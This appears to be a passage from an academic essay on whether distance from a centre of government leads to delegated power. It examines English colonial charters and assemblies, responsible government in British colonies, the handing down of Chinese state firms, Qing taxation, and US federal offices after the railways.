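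Irigoin and Grafe credit redistribution and bargaining for the lack of serious challenges from within the empire over three centuries. Pizarro's revolt is an exception, though he too claimed to be serving the king. The colonies' distance from Madrid had not changed when the break came after 1808. Napoleon had invaded Spain and seized the king. Regions that had depended on one another's revenue began to fight over it, and no one had the recognised right to settle their disputes.

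## English and British colonies: charters, assemblies and responsible government

Unlike colonists in Spanish America, English colonists could vote on laws and taxes in their own assemblies. Gailmard argues that the crown provided for these assemblies because they served its interests. If he is right, the English colonies are a clearer case of a centre choosing to delegate than the Greek or Spanish ones. But the crown's reasons had more to do with its lack of money, staff and information than with slow mail.

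### Colonies under contract

The crown could legally have kept much tighter control of its colonies. The monarch had to consult Parliament about taxing people in England, but not about taxing his possessions overseas. In Calvin's Case (1608), the judge Edward Coke recognised that English settlers kept certain basic rights, but not a right to any particular institution. Gailmard therefore rejects the common belief that English institutions crossed the Atlantic with the colonists and that the crown could not prevent this.

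The crown did not know what to order its colonists to do. When the London Company's settlers founded Jamestown, Virginia, in 1607, nobody knew how to make money there. The settlers looked for minerals, fought the local Powhatans, came close to destruction several times, and tried several forms of government before they learned to grow a tobacco that English smokers liked. Officials in London could not have told them in advance how to do this.

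After Virginia, most royal charters followed a pattern that Gailmard calls contractual imperialism. The organisers of a colony received long-term control of its internal affairs, and the crown did not review their business decisions. In return, the crown took a share of any minerals and collected customs duties on colonial goods sold in England. Most charters required the organisers to consult a council or assembly. Colonists could defend themselves but could not start conflicts with other Europeans. The rent was symbolic. For example, the holder of the Barbados charter had to provide a white horse whenever the monarch visited the island, and no monarch visited in this period.

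These terms gave colonisers a reason to spend money on finding out what a place could produce. A coloniser who expected the king to take over any profitable business would have had little reason to start one. Similarly, the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model investigates harder when he does not expect his superior to overrule him. The crown could still respond to serious abuse by suing in an English court to revoke a charter whose holders had broken its terms.

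The charters support the middle claim only in part. The crown granted wide powers to distant places, but it might have offered similar terms to a risky and poorly understood venture much closer to home. Gailmard compares the charters to modern government contracts, which officials often sign with firms in the same city.

### Assemblies as a check on governors

A coloniser could use wide powers against the settlers. Gailmard (2017), in *Building a New Imperial State*, models a governor who takes more from settlers than the crown would like. Settlers who expect to lose their crops do not clear land, so the crown loses customs revenue. The crown cannot watch the governor closely, so it lets the settlers restrain him.

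Suppose, with invented figures, that clearing a field costs a planter 30, and that a governor takes 80 per cent of the crop if unchecked but 20 per cent if he faces an assembly. If the crop is worth 100, the planter keeps 20 without an assembly, so he does not plant. With an assembly he keeps 80, so he plants. If the crop is worth 400, he keeps at least 80 and plants in either case. If it is worth 35, he keeps at most 28 and does not plant in either case. The assembly therefore changes his decision only if the crop is worth between 37.5 and 150. Similarly, Gailmard's formal result is that an assembly is necessary for development when the returns to settlers' investment are moderately high.

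Adam Smith saw a similar danger in 1776, arguing that the discretionary powers of colonial officials led to more violence than usual because of the great distance. He thought the English colonies were an exception, with a government that could give "perfect security to the inhabitants of so very distant a province". Unlike Gailmard, *The Origins of English Colonial Governance*, which quotes the remark, explains the exception by the spread of English political and legal institutions wherever English settlers went in large numbers.

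The two explanations are compatible, since settlers may have wanted assemblies because they knew them from home, while the crown allowed them because they were useful. Gailmard reports that the early colonies' institutions varied little with their natural resources or with settlers' death rates, which statistical work has used to explain colonial institutions. This fits poorly with the model, in which the value of an assembly depends on what the land yields. The crown may have written similar charters before it knew what the land would yield.

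### Governors who gave way

Once the colonies were profitable, the crown wanted more control over them. In the late 1670s it tried to make Jamaica's assembly pass a body of laws drafted in England. According to Russell's *The Review of American Colonial Legislation by the King in Council* (1915), the assembly refused, and the two sides compromised. In the 1680s the crown merged the New England colonies under one governor, Sir Edmund Andros, who ruled without an elected assembly. When news of the revolution against James II reached Boston in 1689, the colonists arrested Andros.

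The crown then settled on a system that Gailmard calls regulatory imperialism. Almost every colony had an elected assembly and a governor whom the crown chose and instructed. The crown expected the governor to control the colony's political agenda, especially its finances. *Colonial Assembly Power under Regulatory Imperialism* (Gailmard 2024) describes how the assembly instead took nearly complete control of the money in most colonies.

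In New York, for example, London wanted the colony to fund its governor's salary permanently, and in 1749 the General Assembly sent Governor George Clinton its reasons for refusing. In 1753 the Board of Trade, the London body that handled colonial business, drafted instructions for Clinton's successor in which it complained of the assembly's contempt for royal orders and told him to press for a revenue law "indefinite and without limitation". But he could only recommend such a law, because royal instructions bound governors but not assemblies.

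A governor who depended on the assembly for his salary was hard to discipline from London. The crown could dismiss him, as the trading companies could dismiss their agents, but the people he was supposed to restrain paid him. The assembly could withhold his salary within the year, while a reprimand from London might take much longer to arrive or never come.

Governors also found ways to avoid blame. *The Royal Disallowance* (Andrews, 1914) describes how Governor Johnston of North Carolina complained to the Board about the many acts he had been compelled to sign. In 1734 the governor of Barbados signed a bill and then apparently sent London evidence against it, so that the crown would annul it. This way he could satisfy the assembly and leave his superiors to refuse. Other governors took advantage of vague instructions. Under one instruction, they could not approve laws "of an unusual or extraordinary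 nature" unless the laws would take effect only with the crown's consent, and a governor under pressure could say that he had honestly thought a law ordinary.

London could seldom tell whether a governor had given way because he had to or because it suited him. Chinese emperors faced the same uncertainty when their officials departed from the rules. When Arthur Dobbs, another governor of North Carolina, tried to justify disobeying, the Board replied that the crown's interests would not be secure if other people's opinions could release a governor from his orders. Andrews concludes that even the threat of dismissal did not keep governors obedient.

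Gailmard argues that the crown failed because each part of the system protected the others. The crown needed strong governors to weaken the assemblies, but the assemblies controlled the money that would have made governors strong. In *Can Colonial Institutions Be Good for Democracy?*, Grzymala-Busse describes British rule, on Gailmard's account, as a "hodgepodge" of imperfect institutions and workarounds. The crown had chosen the early charters for good reasons, but it had not planned the power the assemblies later gained.

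### Sending laws to London

The crown had a second way to block unwelcome laws. Most colonies had to send their acts to England, where the Privy Council, the monarch's body of advisers, could annul ("disallow") them. An act usually went from the Council to one of its committees, then to the Board of Trade, and then to a lawyer. The Board might also consult merchants, the bishop of London, former governors or the colony's agent in England. The Board's report then went back up to the Council, which nearly always followed its committee's advice.

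Russell counted 8,563 acts from the mainland colonies, of which the Council disallowed 469, or 5.5 per cent. For 437 disallowed laws, the average time between enactment and disallowance was about three years and five months. The Council disallowed 41 per cent of them within two years, and 35 per cent had been in force for more than four years. The order then took one to three months to reach the colony.

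If the act took about as long to reach England, the two voyages made up at most six months of the total of about three years and eight months. Most of the rest was waiting on land. Governors and their secretaries often neglected to send laws, and the Board complained in 1754 that it had heard nothing from New Hampshire for two and a half years. In 1739 Pennsylvania's agent found 26 of its acts in a corner of the Board's office, covered in dust. A Virginia law of 1663 that punished Quakers for meeting to worship escaped notice until 1718. Faster ships would have done little to shorten most of these delays.

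Slow review in London could favour either side, depending on whether a law was in force in the meantime. An ordinary colonial law took effect at once and remained valid until news of its disallowance arrived, so delay favoured the assembly. London therefore told governors to insist that certain kinds of law include a suspending clause, which kept them from taking effect until the crown approved them. Delay then favoured London. In 1764 Virginia's assembly refused to put such a clause in a bill against a cattle disease, because the damage would be done before an answer came. Fourteen months later the Board permitted the governor to sign the bill, if the colony still needed it, and praised him for obeying his instructions.

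Assemblies could avoid review by passing temporary laws. An act that lasted a year or two would usually expire before the Council could annul it, and the assembly could then pass it again. About 17 per cent of Massachusetts acts, 8 per cent of New York's and 4 per cent of Pennsylvania's expired within two years. But Russell doubts that evasion was the usual motive or that it worked well, except possibly in Pennsylvania. Many of these acts dealt with properly temporary matters, such as annual taxes and defence, and the Board would probably notice an objectionable clause when the assembly renewed it.

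Passing a disallowed law again was more effective. In 1700 Pennsylvania guaranteed juries in all cases, which interfered with the admiralty courts that enforced the trade laws without juries. The Council disallowed the act, the assembly passed a modified version, and the Council disallowed that as well. The assembly then passed it a third time. Each time, the law stayed in force until London responded.

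The low share of disallowed acts is ambiguous, as Aghion and Tirole would expect. London may have had little control, or assemblies and governors may have avoided laws they expected it to reject. Shares ranged from 2.8 per cent in Massachusetts to 15.5 per cent in Pennsylvania, although the two were similarly far from London. Pennsylvania's governors received only the general royal instructions about trade, so they probably stopped fewer objectionable bills themselves. Gailmard (2019), in *Imperial Politics, English Law, and the Strategic Foundations of Constitutional Review*, models London's review of colonial laws as pressure on governors. A governor who fears that London will annul a law and punish him has more reason to veto it, even while the assembly presses him to sign.

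Russell thinks the crown got most of what it wanted in trade by reviewing colonial laws. Assemblies gave up trying to tax English goods and to encourage industries that would compete with England's. The crown had less success in protecting its governors' powers or limiting paper money, which the colonies badly needed as a medium of exchange. His evidence comes mostly from English records, which may make the officials who kept them look better than they were. Still, it suggests that the crown kept real authority over external trade long after losing it over colonial budgets.

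### Burke and the American break

On 22 March 1775, four weeks before fighting began in Massachusetts, the member of Parliament Edmund Burke argued for compromise with the colonies. In *On Moving His Resolutions for Conciliation with the Colonies*, he traced the Americans' fierce attachment to liberty to their English descent, elected assemblies, Protestantism in the north, slavery in the south, widespread study of the law, and distance from Britain. Burke said that nothing could stop three thousand miles of ocean from weakening government: "Seas roll, and months pass between the order and the execution". He added that the lack of a quick explanation of a single point could defeat a whole system.

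Burke argued that any large empire, not only Britain's, had to accept looser control at its edges. He said the Ottoman sultan could not govern Egypt as he governed Thrace, and that Spain also had to give way in its provinces. He wanted Parliament to repeal the punitive laws of 1774 and return to its earlier "salutary neglect" of the colonies.

Distance explains why Britain found it hard to force the colonies to obey, but not why the crisis came when it did. Packet times on the Jamaica route barely changed over the century, but British policy changed after the Seven Years' War ended in 1763 and left Britain with large debts and an army to support in America. Parliament taxed the colonies' imports and legal documents, tightened customs enforcement, and in 1774 closed the port of Boston and altered the Massachusetts charter. Colonists who had accepted loose control for decades now faced demands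 that threatened their assemblies' power over money.

Nova Scotia, Jamaica and Barbados also count against Burke's argument from distance, since they were an ocean away from Britain too but did not join the American revolt. Caribbean planters relied on British troops to put down revolts by the people they enslaved, and on a protected British market for their sugar, so they had more to lose from a break with Britain than the colonists who rebelled.

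Burke partly agrees that policy caused the trouble, since the return to neglect he recommended would have helped only if it had. His argument is best read as a warning about enforcement. A centre can claim powers over a distant place for a long time if it rarely uses them, because its ability to enforce them is rarely tested.

Representation in Parliament might have been an alternative to local autonomy. Martin (1973), in *Empire Federalism and Imperial Parliamentary Union, 1820-1870*, notes that Benjamin Franklin and Adam Smith liked the idea of American members in the House of Commons, while Burke dismissed it as impracticable. The idea came back repeatedly between the 1830s and the 1850s, when steamships were making the journey easier. Lord John Russell and Benjamin Disraeli, who both became prime minister, favoured it at some point, but neither provided for colonial members in his reform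 bills. The difficulty of the voyage can therefore hardly have been the only obstacle.

### Responsible government

Britain's remaining North American colonies had assemblies, but governors chose their own advisers and could keep them in office against the assembly's wishes. Rebellions broke out in Upper and Lower Canada, now southern Ontario and Quebec, in 1837 and 1838. The British government sent John George Lambton, Earl of Durham, to investigate. His *Report on the Affairs of British North America* (1839) recommended that the governor take his ministers from the party that could command a majority in the assembly. London would keep control only of the constitution, foreign relations, external trade and public land. This arrangement, which became known as responsible government, resembles Aghion and Tirole's advice to delegate local matters and keep those that affect the whole organisation.

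Lord John Russell, then colonial secretary, objected that a governor might receive orders from the queen and contrary advice from his ministers, and could not follow both. Earlier American governors had faced the same conflict. Durham proposed dividing areas of government between Britain and the colony so that the orders and the advice would seldom clash.

London united the two Canadas in 1841, as Durham had advised, but did not fully accept responsible government until 1848. Nova Scotia was the first colony to get it, in February, and the Province of Canada followed in March. Responsible government was tested in 1849, when the Canadian assembly voted to compensate people in Lower Canada for property lost in the rebellions. Opponents said the money would reward rebels. The governor general, Lord Elgin, signed the bill on his ministers' advice, and rioters burned down the parliament building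 in Montreal. As Martin describes, the British House of Commons refused to demand that the government intervene, which set a precedent for colonial self-government.

| Colony | Responsible government | Telegraph connection with London |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Scotia and the Province of Canada | 1848 | 1866 |
| New South Wales, Victoria, Tasmania and South Australia | 1855–1857 | 1872 |
| New Zealand | 1856 | 1876 |
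| Cape Colony | 1872 | 1879 |
| Western Australia | 1890 | 1877 |
| Natal | 1893 | 1879 |

In all these places, formal autonomy grew while message delays shrank. Sailing packets took 25 to 41 days from Falmouth to Halifax in 1816, but the first Cunard mail steamer took under thirteen from Liverpool in 1840. When Nova Scotia gained self-government, its mail was more than twice as fast as a generation earlier. Western Australia and Natal gained self-government after the telegraph had cut the delay to hours or days. If slow messages had been London's main reason for delegating powers, it should have been taking them back as messages got faster.

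Delay may still have had some effect that stronger forces hid. Britain had less reason to control colonial trade after it adopted free trade in the 1840s, and it wanted settlers to pay for their own defence. In the drift example, a centre whose aims conflict less with the governor's should delegate even when delays are shorter. The change is clear in tariff policy. The Privy Council had stopped the American assemblies from taxing English goods, but when the Province of Canada raised its duties on British manufactured goods in 1859, London let the law stand despite protests from Sheffield manufacturers.

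Distance also does not explain the order in which the colonies gained self-government. Western Australia and New South Wales were both very far from London, yet Western Australia waited some 35 years longer. It had only about 50,000 settlers in 1890 and had long depended on British money. In Natal, Europeans made up less than a tenth of the population, and the British government doubted that they could pay for their own defence or would govern the African majority fairly.

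Jamaica, by contrast, came under direct British rule in 1866. Black Jamaicans had rebelled at Morant Bay the year before, and the governor's forces had killed hundreds of people while suppressing the rising. The island's mostly white assembly then gave up its powers. Steamships had sped up communication with London here too, but the assembly preferred rule from London to the prospect of a Black electorate.

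### Whom self-rule left out

The assemblies answered to their voters, who in the American colonies were mostly property-owning white men. Burke noticed that slaveholders in the south were especially proud of their liberty, which was to them "a kind of rank and privilege". London sometimes protected people whom an assembly mistreated, but distant rule did not guarantee better treatment. London disallowed Virginia's law against Quakers, and two Massachusetts acts that taxed Quakers to support other people's ministers. But it also repeatedly disallowed prohibitive duties on the import of enslaved Africans, partly to protect British traders.

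Durham wanted self-government for Canada partly because he expected its English-speaking population to dominate. As Alloprof's *The Durham Report* explains, he recommended uniting the two colonies to speed up the assimilation of the French-speaking Canadiens. Assimilation failed because French-speaking politicians formed alliances with English-speaking reformers and shared in the government of 1848. Indigenous peoples had no comparable share of power. In 1860 Britain transferred responsibility for them to the Province of Canada, whose voters wanted their land.

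When settlers in New Zealand gained responsible government in 1856, the governor kept control of Māori affairs. Few Māori could vote, because voters had to hold property individually and Māori held most of their land in common. During the wars of the 1860s, London handed Māori affairs to the settlers' ministers. An 1863 law let the colony confiscate the land of Māori it judged to be in rebellion, and the government took more than a million hectares. The settlers' parliament was only partly responsible for the loss, because an imperial governor and imperial troops had begun the invasion of the Waikato region.

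Britain tried to protect Aboriginal people when Western Australia became self-governing. The new constitution set aside £5,000 a year for their welfare, or 1 per cent of the colony's revenue once that exceeded £500,000, under a board that answered to the governor rather than the ministers. The premier, John Forrest, campaigned against the provision, and after a gold rush greatly increased the sum, Britain agreed to its repeal in 1897. The British government knew what the colonists wanted and could have refused within days. Aboriginal people had no assembly with which to restrain the settlers, who could use theirs to restrain a governor.

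A dispute in Natal tested London's power more directly. In 1906 a colonial court martial sentenced twelve African men to death for killing two policemen during protests against a new poll tax. The colonial secretary, Lord Elgin, whose father had signed the Canadian bill in 1849, telegraphed an order to suspend the executions. The message arrived in time, but Natal's ministers resigned in protest, and the governments of Australia and New Zealand expressed concern about interference in a self-governing colony. Elgin gave way, and a firing squad shot the men on 2 April.

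## Statistical comparisons of near and distant places

Western Australia and Natal differed in many ways from the colonies that gained self-government earlier, so their histories cannot isolate the effect of distance. Statistical studies try to isolate it by comparing many places and adjusting for their other differences. The most direct test uses Chinese state-owned firms to examine whether centres grant wider powers to distant places than to near ones.

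### Chinese state firms

China's central, provincial, municipal and county governments each oversee their own state firms. In 1996 more than a third of these firms were losing money, and over the following decade governments transferred some of their firms to lower governments. The lower government could not refuse, and it took over the firm's profits, debts, subsidies and the power to appoint its managers. This is delegation in the strict sense, because the higher government gave up powers it could have kept.

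*Hayek, Local Information, and Commanding Heights* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2017) followed 17,546 firms from 1998 to 2007. It measured each firm's distance from the city of the government overseeing it on a logarithmic scale, so that moving from 10 to 20 kilometres counts the same as from 100 to 200. Governments handed 1,516 of the firms down to lower-level governments. These firms were typically about 66 kilometres away, while the others were about 14.

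Distant firms might also have been smaller or less profitable, so Huang and colleagues compared firms under the same government and allowed for size, profits, industry and year. By their estimate, doubling the distance raised a firm's chance of being handed down by about 0.4 percentage points a year. An elevenfold increase, which is one standard deviation in their sample, raised it by 1.3 points. That is large relative to the average chance of about 2.2 per cent a year, but most of the distant firms were still not handed down.

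The most likely reason is that governments knew less about distant firms. The effect of distance was 28 per cent smaller in provinces with road networks one standard deviation better than average. It was 23 per cent larger in industries where productivity varied unusually widely between firms, so officials could infer little about any one factory from general knowledge of the industry. The effect was also smaller for firms with some private owners, who could monitor the firm themselves. In 2003 the government of Shandong province listed a remote location as a reason to transfer a firm to a lower level of government.

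All these firms had telephones, so message delay can hardly be the explanation. An official in Beijing could get an answer from a manager the same day but still could not easily check it. This fits Dessein's model, in which faster messages need not remove the reason to delegate.

The centre's priorities could outweigh distance, as Aghion and Tirole would expect. Among firms the central government oversaw, distance had almost no effect in strategic industries such as oil, arms, aerospace and electricity.

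The main threat to this inference is that firms were not randomly assigned to places. A remote firm might be less valuable in ways that don't show up in its accounts, perhaps because it is far from customers and suppliers. If so, distance from another large city should matter too. Huang and colleagues tested this using distance to Shanghai for centrally overseen firms, and distance to the largest city other than the capital for the rest. The estimated effect was about an eleventh as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

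They also used an episode from the 1960s and 1970s, when China moved many firms inland for fear of war with the United States or the Soviet Union. Planners chose the sites for safety, decades before they considered handing firms down. An estimate based on this episode is more than four times the original one, but it is very imprecise, with a 90 per cent confidence interval that runs from slightly below the original estimate to about ten times as high. Firms hidden in the interior may also have been hard to run for reasons unrelated to their distance from their overseers.

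Distance did not predict which firms governments privatised or which disappeared from the survey. This is evidence against the idea that governments simply wanted to be rid of remote firms, whose losses they had to cover. Huang and colleagues also found almost no sign that distance mattered more where firms were profitable or corruption was common, as it should have if officials kept nearby firms because it was easier to extract money from them.

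The study is therefore good evidence for a version of the middle claim, though power moved from one set of officials to another. The higher government still appointed the lower one, and the firms' managers did not necessarily gain any freedom. Xu (2018), one of the researchers, adds in a summary, *Hayek, Local Information, and the Decentralization of Chinese State-owned Enterprises*, that big data could not replace local knowledge because it does not capture people's preferences and new ideas. The study did not test this claim, though it may be right.

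### Thin government far from Beijing

The Qing emperors had much slower communications. Even urgent news took eight days to travel from Wuchang to Beijing. In Sng's model, an emperor who cannot stop his officials' extortion keeps official taxes low to avoid a revolt, and the less closely he can watch his officials, the lower he keeps those taxes.

The emperor sets an official tax, and the local magistrate adds a surcharge that he keeps. The magistrate raises the surcharge until the extra money is no longer worth the extra risk of punishment. Where supervision is weak, that risk rises more slowly with the surcharge, so he charges more, which leaves less room for the official tax.

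This example uses invented figures. Peasants revolt if they lose more than 40 per cent of their output, and the magistrate's risk of punishment rises with the square of his surcharge. A magistrate far from the capital is half as likely to be punished as one nearby who takes the same share. The table shows what happens in each place when output grows by half and the punishment stays the same.

| County | Output | Surcharge | Official tax | Emperor's revenue |
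|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the capital | 100 | 10% | 30% | 30 |
| Near the capital | 150 | 15% | 25% | 37.5 |
| Far away | 100 | 20% | 20% | 20 |
| Far away | 150 | 30% | 10% | 15 |

The peasants lose 40 per cent in every case. Growth raises the emperor's revenue near the capital but lowers it far away, because a richer county gives the magistrate more to steal. The emperor has less reason to pay for officials in a county from which he gains little, so the model predicts fewer officials in distant regions.

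Sng tested these predictions on Chinese prefectures, the units between province and county, as they stood around 1820. He measured their distance from Beijing largely along the imperial post routes. Both the land tax per head and the number of counties per unit of area fell with distance, after allowing for population density. Patterns this strong would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred if distance made no difference. Both patterns held when he left out prefectures more than 2,000 kilometres from Beijing, about a third of the total.

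This test's weakness is that China had only one capital. Places far from Beijing lie mostly to the south and west, so anything else that changes in those directions, such as crops, terrain or the date of settlement, could produce a similar pattern. The Qing might also have inherited the map of counties from earlier dynasties. Sng checked this by measuring distance from two former capitals, Kaifeng and Nanjing, and found no clear relationship. But the Ming also ruled from Beijing for most of their time in power, so the check cannot rule out inheritance from them. The Qing kept the number of counties at about 1,500 while the population nearly tripled, which suggests they seldom redrew the map to suit their own needs.

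The trend in revenue also fits the model. Sng estimates that the state's tax revenue could have fed and clothed 9.6 per cent of the population in 1685 but only 2.3 per cent in 1848, after a long period of growth.

Thin government of this kind is different from granted autonomy. Until 1850 the emperor had to approve all important decisions and every death sentence, however far away the county. Clans and local notables settled many disputes because there were so few officials, but the emperor tolerated this more than he chose it. Official taxes were light, but the total burden was not. One estimate that Sng cites puts the average magistrate's unofficial income in the early nineteenth century at 30,000 taels of silver a year, when his official pay was at most about 2,300.

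The court granted the provinces wider powers in the 1850s because of widespread rebellion, while their distance from Beijing stayed the same. It never fully recovered these powers. When war with Japan broke out in 1894, only Manchuria and Zhili, the province around Beijing, mobilised, and in 1911 most provinces declared their independence.

### Japan and a rival explanation

Comparing China with a smaller country avoids the problem of having only one capital but introduces other problems. *Asia's little divergence* (Sng and Moriguchi, 2014) compares Qing China with Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers from 1600 to 1868. The shogun directly governed about 15 per cent of Japan's farmland through appointed magistrates, much as the emperor governed China. The eighteen provinces where almost all Chinese people lived covered nearly 90 times the area of the shogun's domain.

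On the eve of the Opium War of 1839–1842, the Chinese state collected at most 2 per cent of national income in tax, compared with more than 15 per cent in the shogun's domain. Urgent messages travelled at similar speeds in the two countries, about 130 kilometres a day between Edo (now Tokyo) and Osaka and 100 between Beijing and Shanghai. The shogun's advantage was that he had less territory to supervise.

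Japan's shoguns and China's emperors both used audits, travelling inspectors and petitions from the public to catch dishonest officials. The shogunate put petition boxes in major cities from 1720 and investigated each complaint until the regime ended. Two Chinese emperors invited petitions but withdrew the invitation because they received far more than they could handle, a problem that faster mail would not have solved.

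The evidence on public services partly fits the model. In the later eighteenth century the shogun's government minted about 35 copper coins per person a year, while China's minted 15. But in 1751 China stored more grain per person than Japan, which doesn't fit the prediction that a large state always provides less. By 1843 China's reserves had fallen by more than half while Japan's had grown, which fits the prediction that a large state weakens as its economy expands.

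Sng and Moriguchi argue that peace and the Confucian ideal of light taxation cannot explain the difference in tax revenue between China and Japan, because both countries had them. But the two countries differed in many other ways, including how they collected taxes. Japanese villages were collectively responsible for their taxes, so magistrates rarely dealt with individual households and had fewer chances to extort money. China had once used a similar system, but it broke down as families moved to the frontier and left their neighbours to pay what they owed. Geography may therefore have affected taxation through migration as well as supervision.

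The comparison also counts against a simple link between distance and autonomy. Most of the rest of Japan belonged to some 260 lords, who had almost complete control of their domains. The shogun could not tax their land. To keep them loyal, he made them spend alternate years in Edo and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. Japan's local rulers therefore had much more autonomy than Chinese magistrates, even though Japan was far smaller than China.

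Ma and Rubin (2017), in *The Paradox of Power*, explain China's low taxes differently. The emperor could seize any official's property, and in a crisis he would be tempted to. A high salary was worth less to an official because the emperor knew exactly how much he could take back. Officials were safer with a low salary and an unrecorded income that the emperor could not find, so he set taxes low to leave them room to collect it. In this account, poor supervision helps the emperor, much as overload helps the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, because it makes officials' income secure enough to keep them loyal.

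Ma and Rubin point to a reform that began in 1724, when the Yongzheng emperor legalised many local surcharges. Once the money was officially recorded, higher officials diverted funds meant for local use, and the government had largely abandoned the policy by the end of the century. This is evidence that local income was insecure once higher officials could see it, though it does not show that any emperor deliberately kept his administration weak.

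Both explanations predict low official taxes and heavy unofficial ones, and both hold that China's size made supervision difficult, so Sng's map of taxes fits both. They differ over what would happen if supervision became easier. Sng's account implies that the emperor would watch his officials more closely and raise taxes. According to Ma and Rubin, he might be better off leaving them alone, unless a constitution or a parliament stopped him from confiscating what he found.

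### Assemblies in Europe and the colonies

Distance can also make it harder for people in remote places to watch the centre. In *When Distance Mattered*, Stasavage (2010) studied representative assemblies in Europe from 1250 to 1750, combining his data with maps of borders and population. The data cover 30 states, according to *The Legacy of Representation in Medieval Europe for Incomes and Institutions Today* (Pavlik and Young, 2017). Stasavage measured distance by each state's geographic size and found that it strongly affected the form of representation. Compact states could sustain active assemblies much more easily, because travel and communication were costly.

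Small states also differed from large ones in other ways. Some were trading cities, where merchants who lent to the government had the money and a reason to monitor it. Cause and effect may also run in the other direction. Stasavage suggests that assemblies could have helped small states survive beside much larger neighbours. If small states without assemblies were more likely to disappear, the survivors would show a link between size and representation even if travel had never prevented anyone from attending an assembly.

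A large state could instead hold assemblies closer to its people. Broadstreet's *When does local representation matter?* reports that provincial assemblies helped govern about a third of France before the Revolution. They bargained with the crown over taxes and kept some of the money for projects such as roads and canals. Elsewhere, royal agents collected taxes without anyone's formal consent. The difficulty of attending a central assembly may therefore be a reason to have regional ones, but a ruler might not allow them.

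*Colonial Institutions and Democracy* (Paine, 2018) records when 119 western European colonies had elected legislatures between 1600 and 1945. It compares them by colonising power and number of European settlers, but does not measure distance. Paine counts a place as a settler colony if Europeans ever made up more than 5 per cent of its population. Britain's settler colonies tended to have elected legislatures, while those of other powers mostly did not, although French ones made some gains after the mid-nineteenth century. The results were similar when he replaced British rule with a measure of how far the colonising country's institutions limited its ruler's power.

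Spanish and Portuguese colonies in the Americas were roughly as far from Europe as the British ones, so distance cannot explain why only the British ones had elected assemblies early on. Britain's parliament is a plausible reason, but there were few colonising powers to compare, and Britain also differed in its laws, religion and trade policies. The French colonies provide a better test because France's government changed while their distance from Paris stayed the same. *Representation in Settler Colonies through 1850* (Lee and Paine, 2024) describes how France went back and forth between democratic and authoritarian government after 1789, and how its colonies' institutions closely followed.

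Not all British settler colonies got an assembly early. Lee and Paine note that British colonies with Catholic or convict populations waited much longer for elections. The British government evidently cared about who would vote, as it did later in Natal.

Where settlers governed themselves, they often kept other people from voting. Paine finds that between 1955 and 1970, African colonies with many European settlers allowed a smaller share of their population to vote than other African colonies. A measure of autonomy that records only whether a colony had an elected legislature would not show this.

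### Reading a correlation with distance

Message delay is hard to separate from the other obstacles of distance in data on Qing prefectures, because they all increased together along the roads from Beijing. Modern comparisons remove most of the delay. Sng and Moriguchi cite research by Campante and Do, who found more corruption in American states whose capitals are isolated from most of the population. This finding, like the evidence from Chinese firms, suggests that distance can weaken oversight even when people can communicate by telephone.

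Places that gain full independence also drop out of the comparison. A study of how British colonies were governed in 1820 would include Barbados but not New York. It would understate the effect of distance on autonomy if the colonies that left were mostly distant, and overstate it if they were mostly closer, as New York was compared with India. Researchers can reduce this problem by following every colony from its foundation.

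The strategic firms far from Beijing are under tight control, which shows that distance alone is not enough to produce autonomy. It is harder to show that distance is a cause, because researchers cannot change a province's distance from the capital in an experiment and have to rule out every other difference between near and distant places as the explanation.

The choice of outcome also limits what a comparison can show. Huang and colleagues could count grants of power because Chinese governments recorded each transfer of a firm. Taxes and county offices show how much the Qing state did in a region, but not who made the remaining decisions there or whether anyone had authorised them. To find out, historians would need a sample of decisions from near and distant places, with a record of who made each one and whether that person had asked permission first.

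## What happened when railways and telegraphs shortened the delay

A new railway or telegraph line shortens the delay in reaching a place without changing its distance from the centre, so it can help separate the effect of slow messages from the other effects of distance. If centres delegate because their orders would arrive too late, they should take decisions back when messages speed up. But if they refuse to delegate because they cannot watch distant agents, they should delegate more once they can reach those agents quickly.

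Both effects can operate at once. In the drift example, suppose s² is 1, an answer takes 50 days, and the governor's bias, b, is 8. The centre loses 50 if it decides and 64 if the governor does, so it keeps control. A telegraph that brings an answer within a day cuts the loss from deciding centrally to 1, which strengthens the case for central control. A railway might halve the delay to 25 days and also carry inspectors, whose visits reduce b to 4. The centre would then lose 25 by deciding and 16 by delegating, so it should delegate.

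### Railways and the US federal government

In the early nineteenth century, the federal government struggled to supervise its officials outside Washington. The Land Office, which sold public land on the frontier, inspected each branch about once a year. In 1837 a senior Treasury official wrote that the only reliable safeguard against embezzlement lay "in the heart and conscience of the individual" who handled the money. Politicians therefore appointed people they knew or whose party loyalty they trusted, and many officials lost their jobs when the president changed.

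In *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem*, Mastrorocco and Teso (2026) examine what happened as the railways grew. They digitised the US government's published lists of its employees from 1817 to 1905, which gave them records of 304,441 civilian officials. They left out some groups, notably the very large Post Office. For each decade, they estimated the quickest journey from Washington to every county by stagecoach, water and rail. On average, the journey time fell by about 70 per cent between 1820 and 1900.

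Railways also brought trade and people, which gave the government reasons to open an office whether or not it could supervise one. Mastrorocco and Teso therefore compared counties with similar amounts of track and similar access to markets but different changes in travel time to Washington. For example, Adams and Medina counties in Ohio gained no track between 1840 and 1860, and their access to markets improved about equally. But in the 1840s, new lines elsewhere cut travel time to Washington by about 20 per cent from Medina and 4 per cent from Adams. As a check, Mastrorocco and Teso repeated the analysis with travel times to eight other large cities, including New York and Chicago, and found no such effect.

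Cutting the journey to Washington by a little more than half raised a county's chance of having any federal staff by about 10 percentage points, from an average of 31 per cent. Mastrorocco and Teso estimate that, without faster travel, about 400 fewer counties would have had federal staff after 1900.

A place can gain offices without gaining autonomy. Mastrorocco and Teso measured delegation by whether a county's federal staff included at least one manager, such as a chief clerk or the head of a local office. They looked only at counties with federal staff and compared those with the same number of employees. Cutting the journey by about 60 per cent raised the chance of having a manager by 12 percentage points, from an average of 32 per cent. An earlier version, Mastrorocco and Teso (2023), listed delegation among its main findings. The published abstract does not mention it, but the result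 still holds.

This result is less secure than the one for offices. The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from almost zero to about 24 points. A manager on the staff list is also only indirect evidence of delegation, since he may have had to refer every important decision to Washington. The residents of a county did not gain autonomy when federal officials arrived and, if anything, came under more of Washington's authority.

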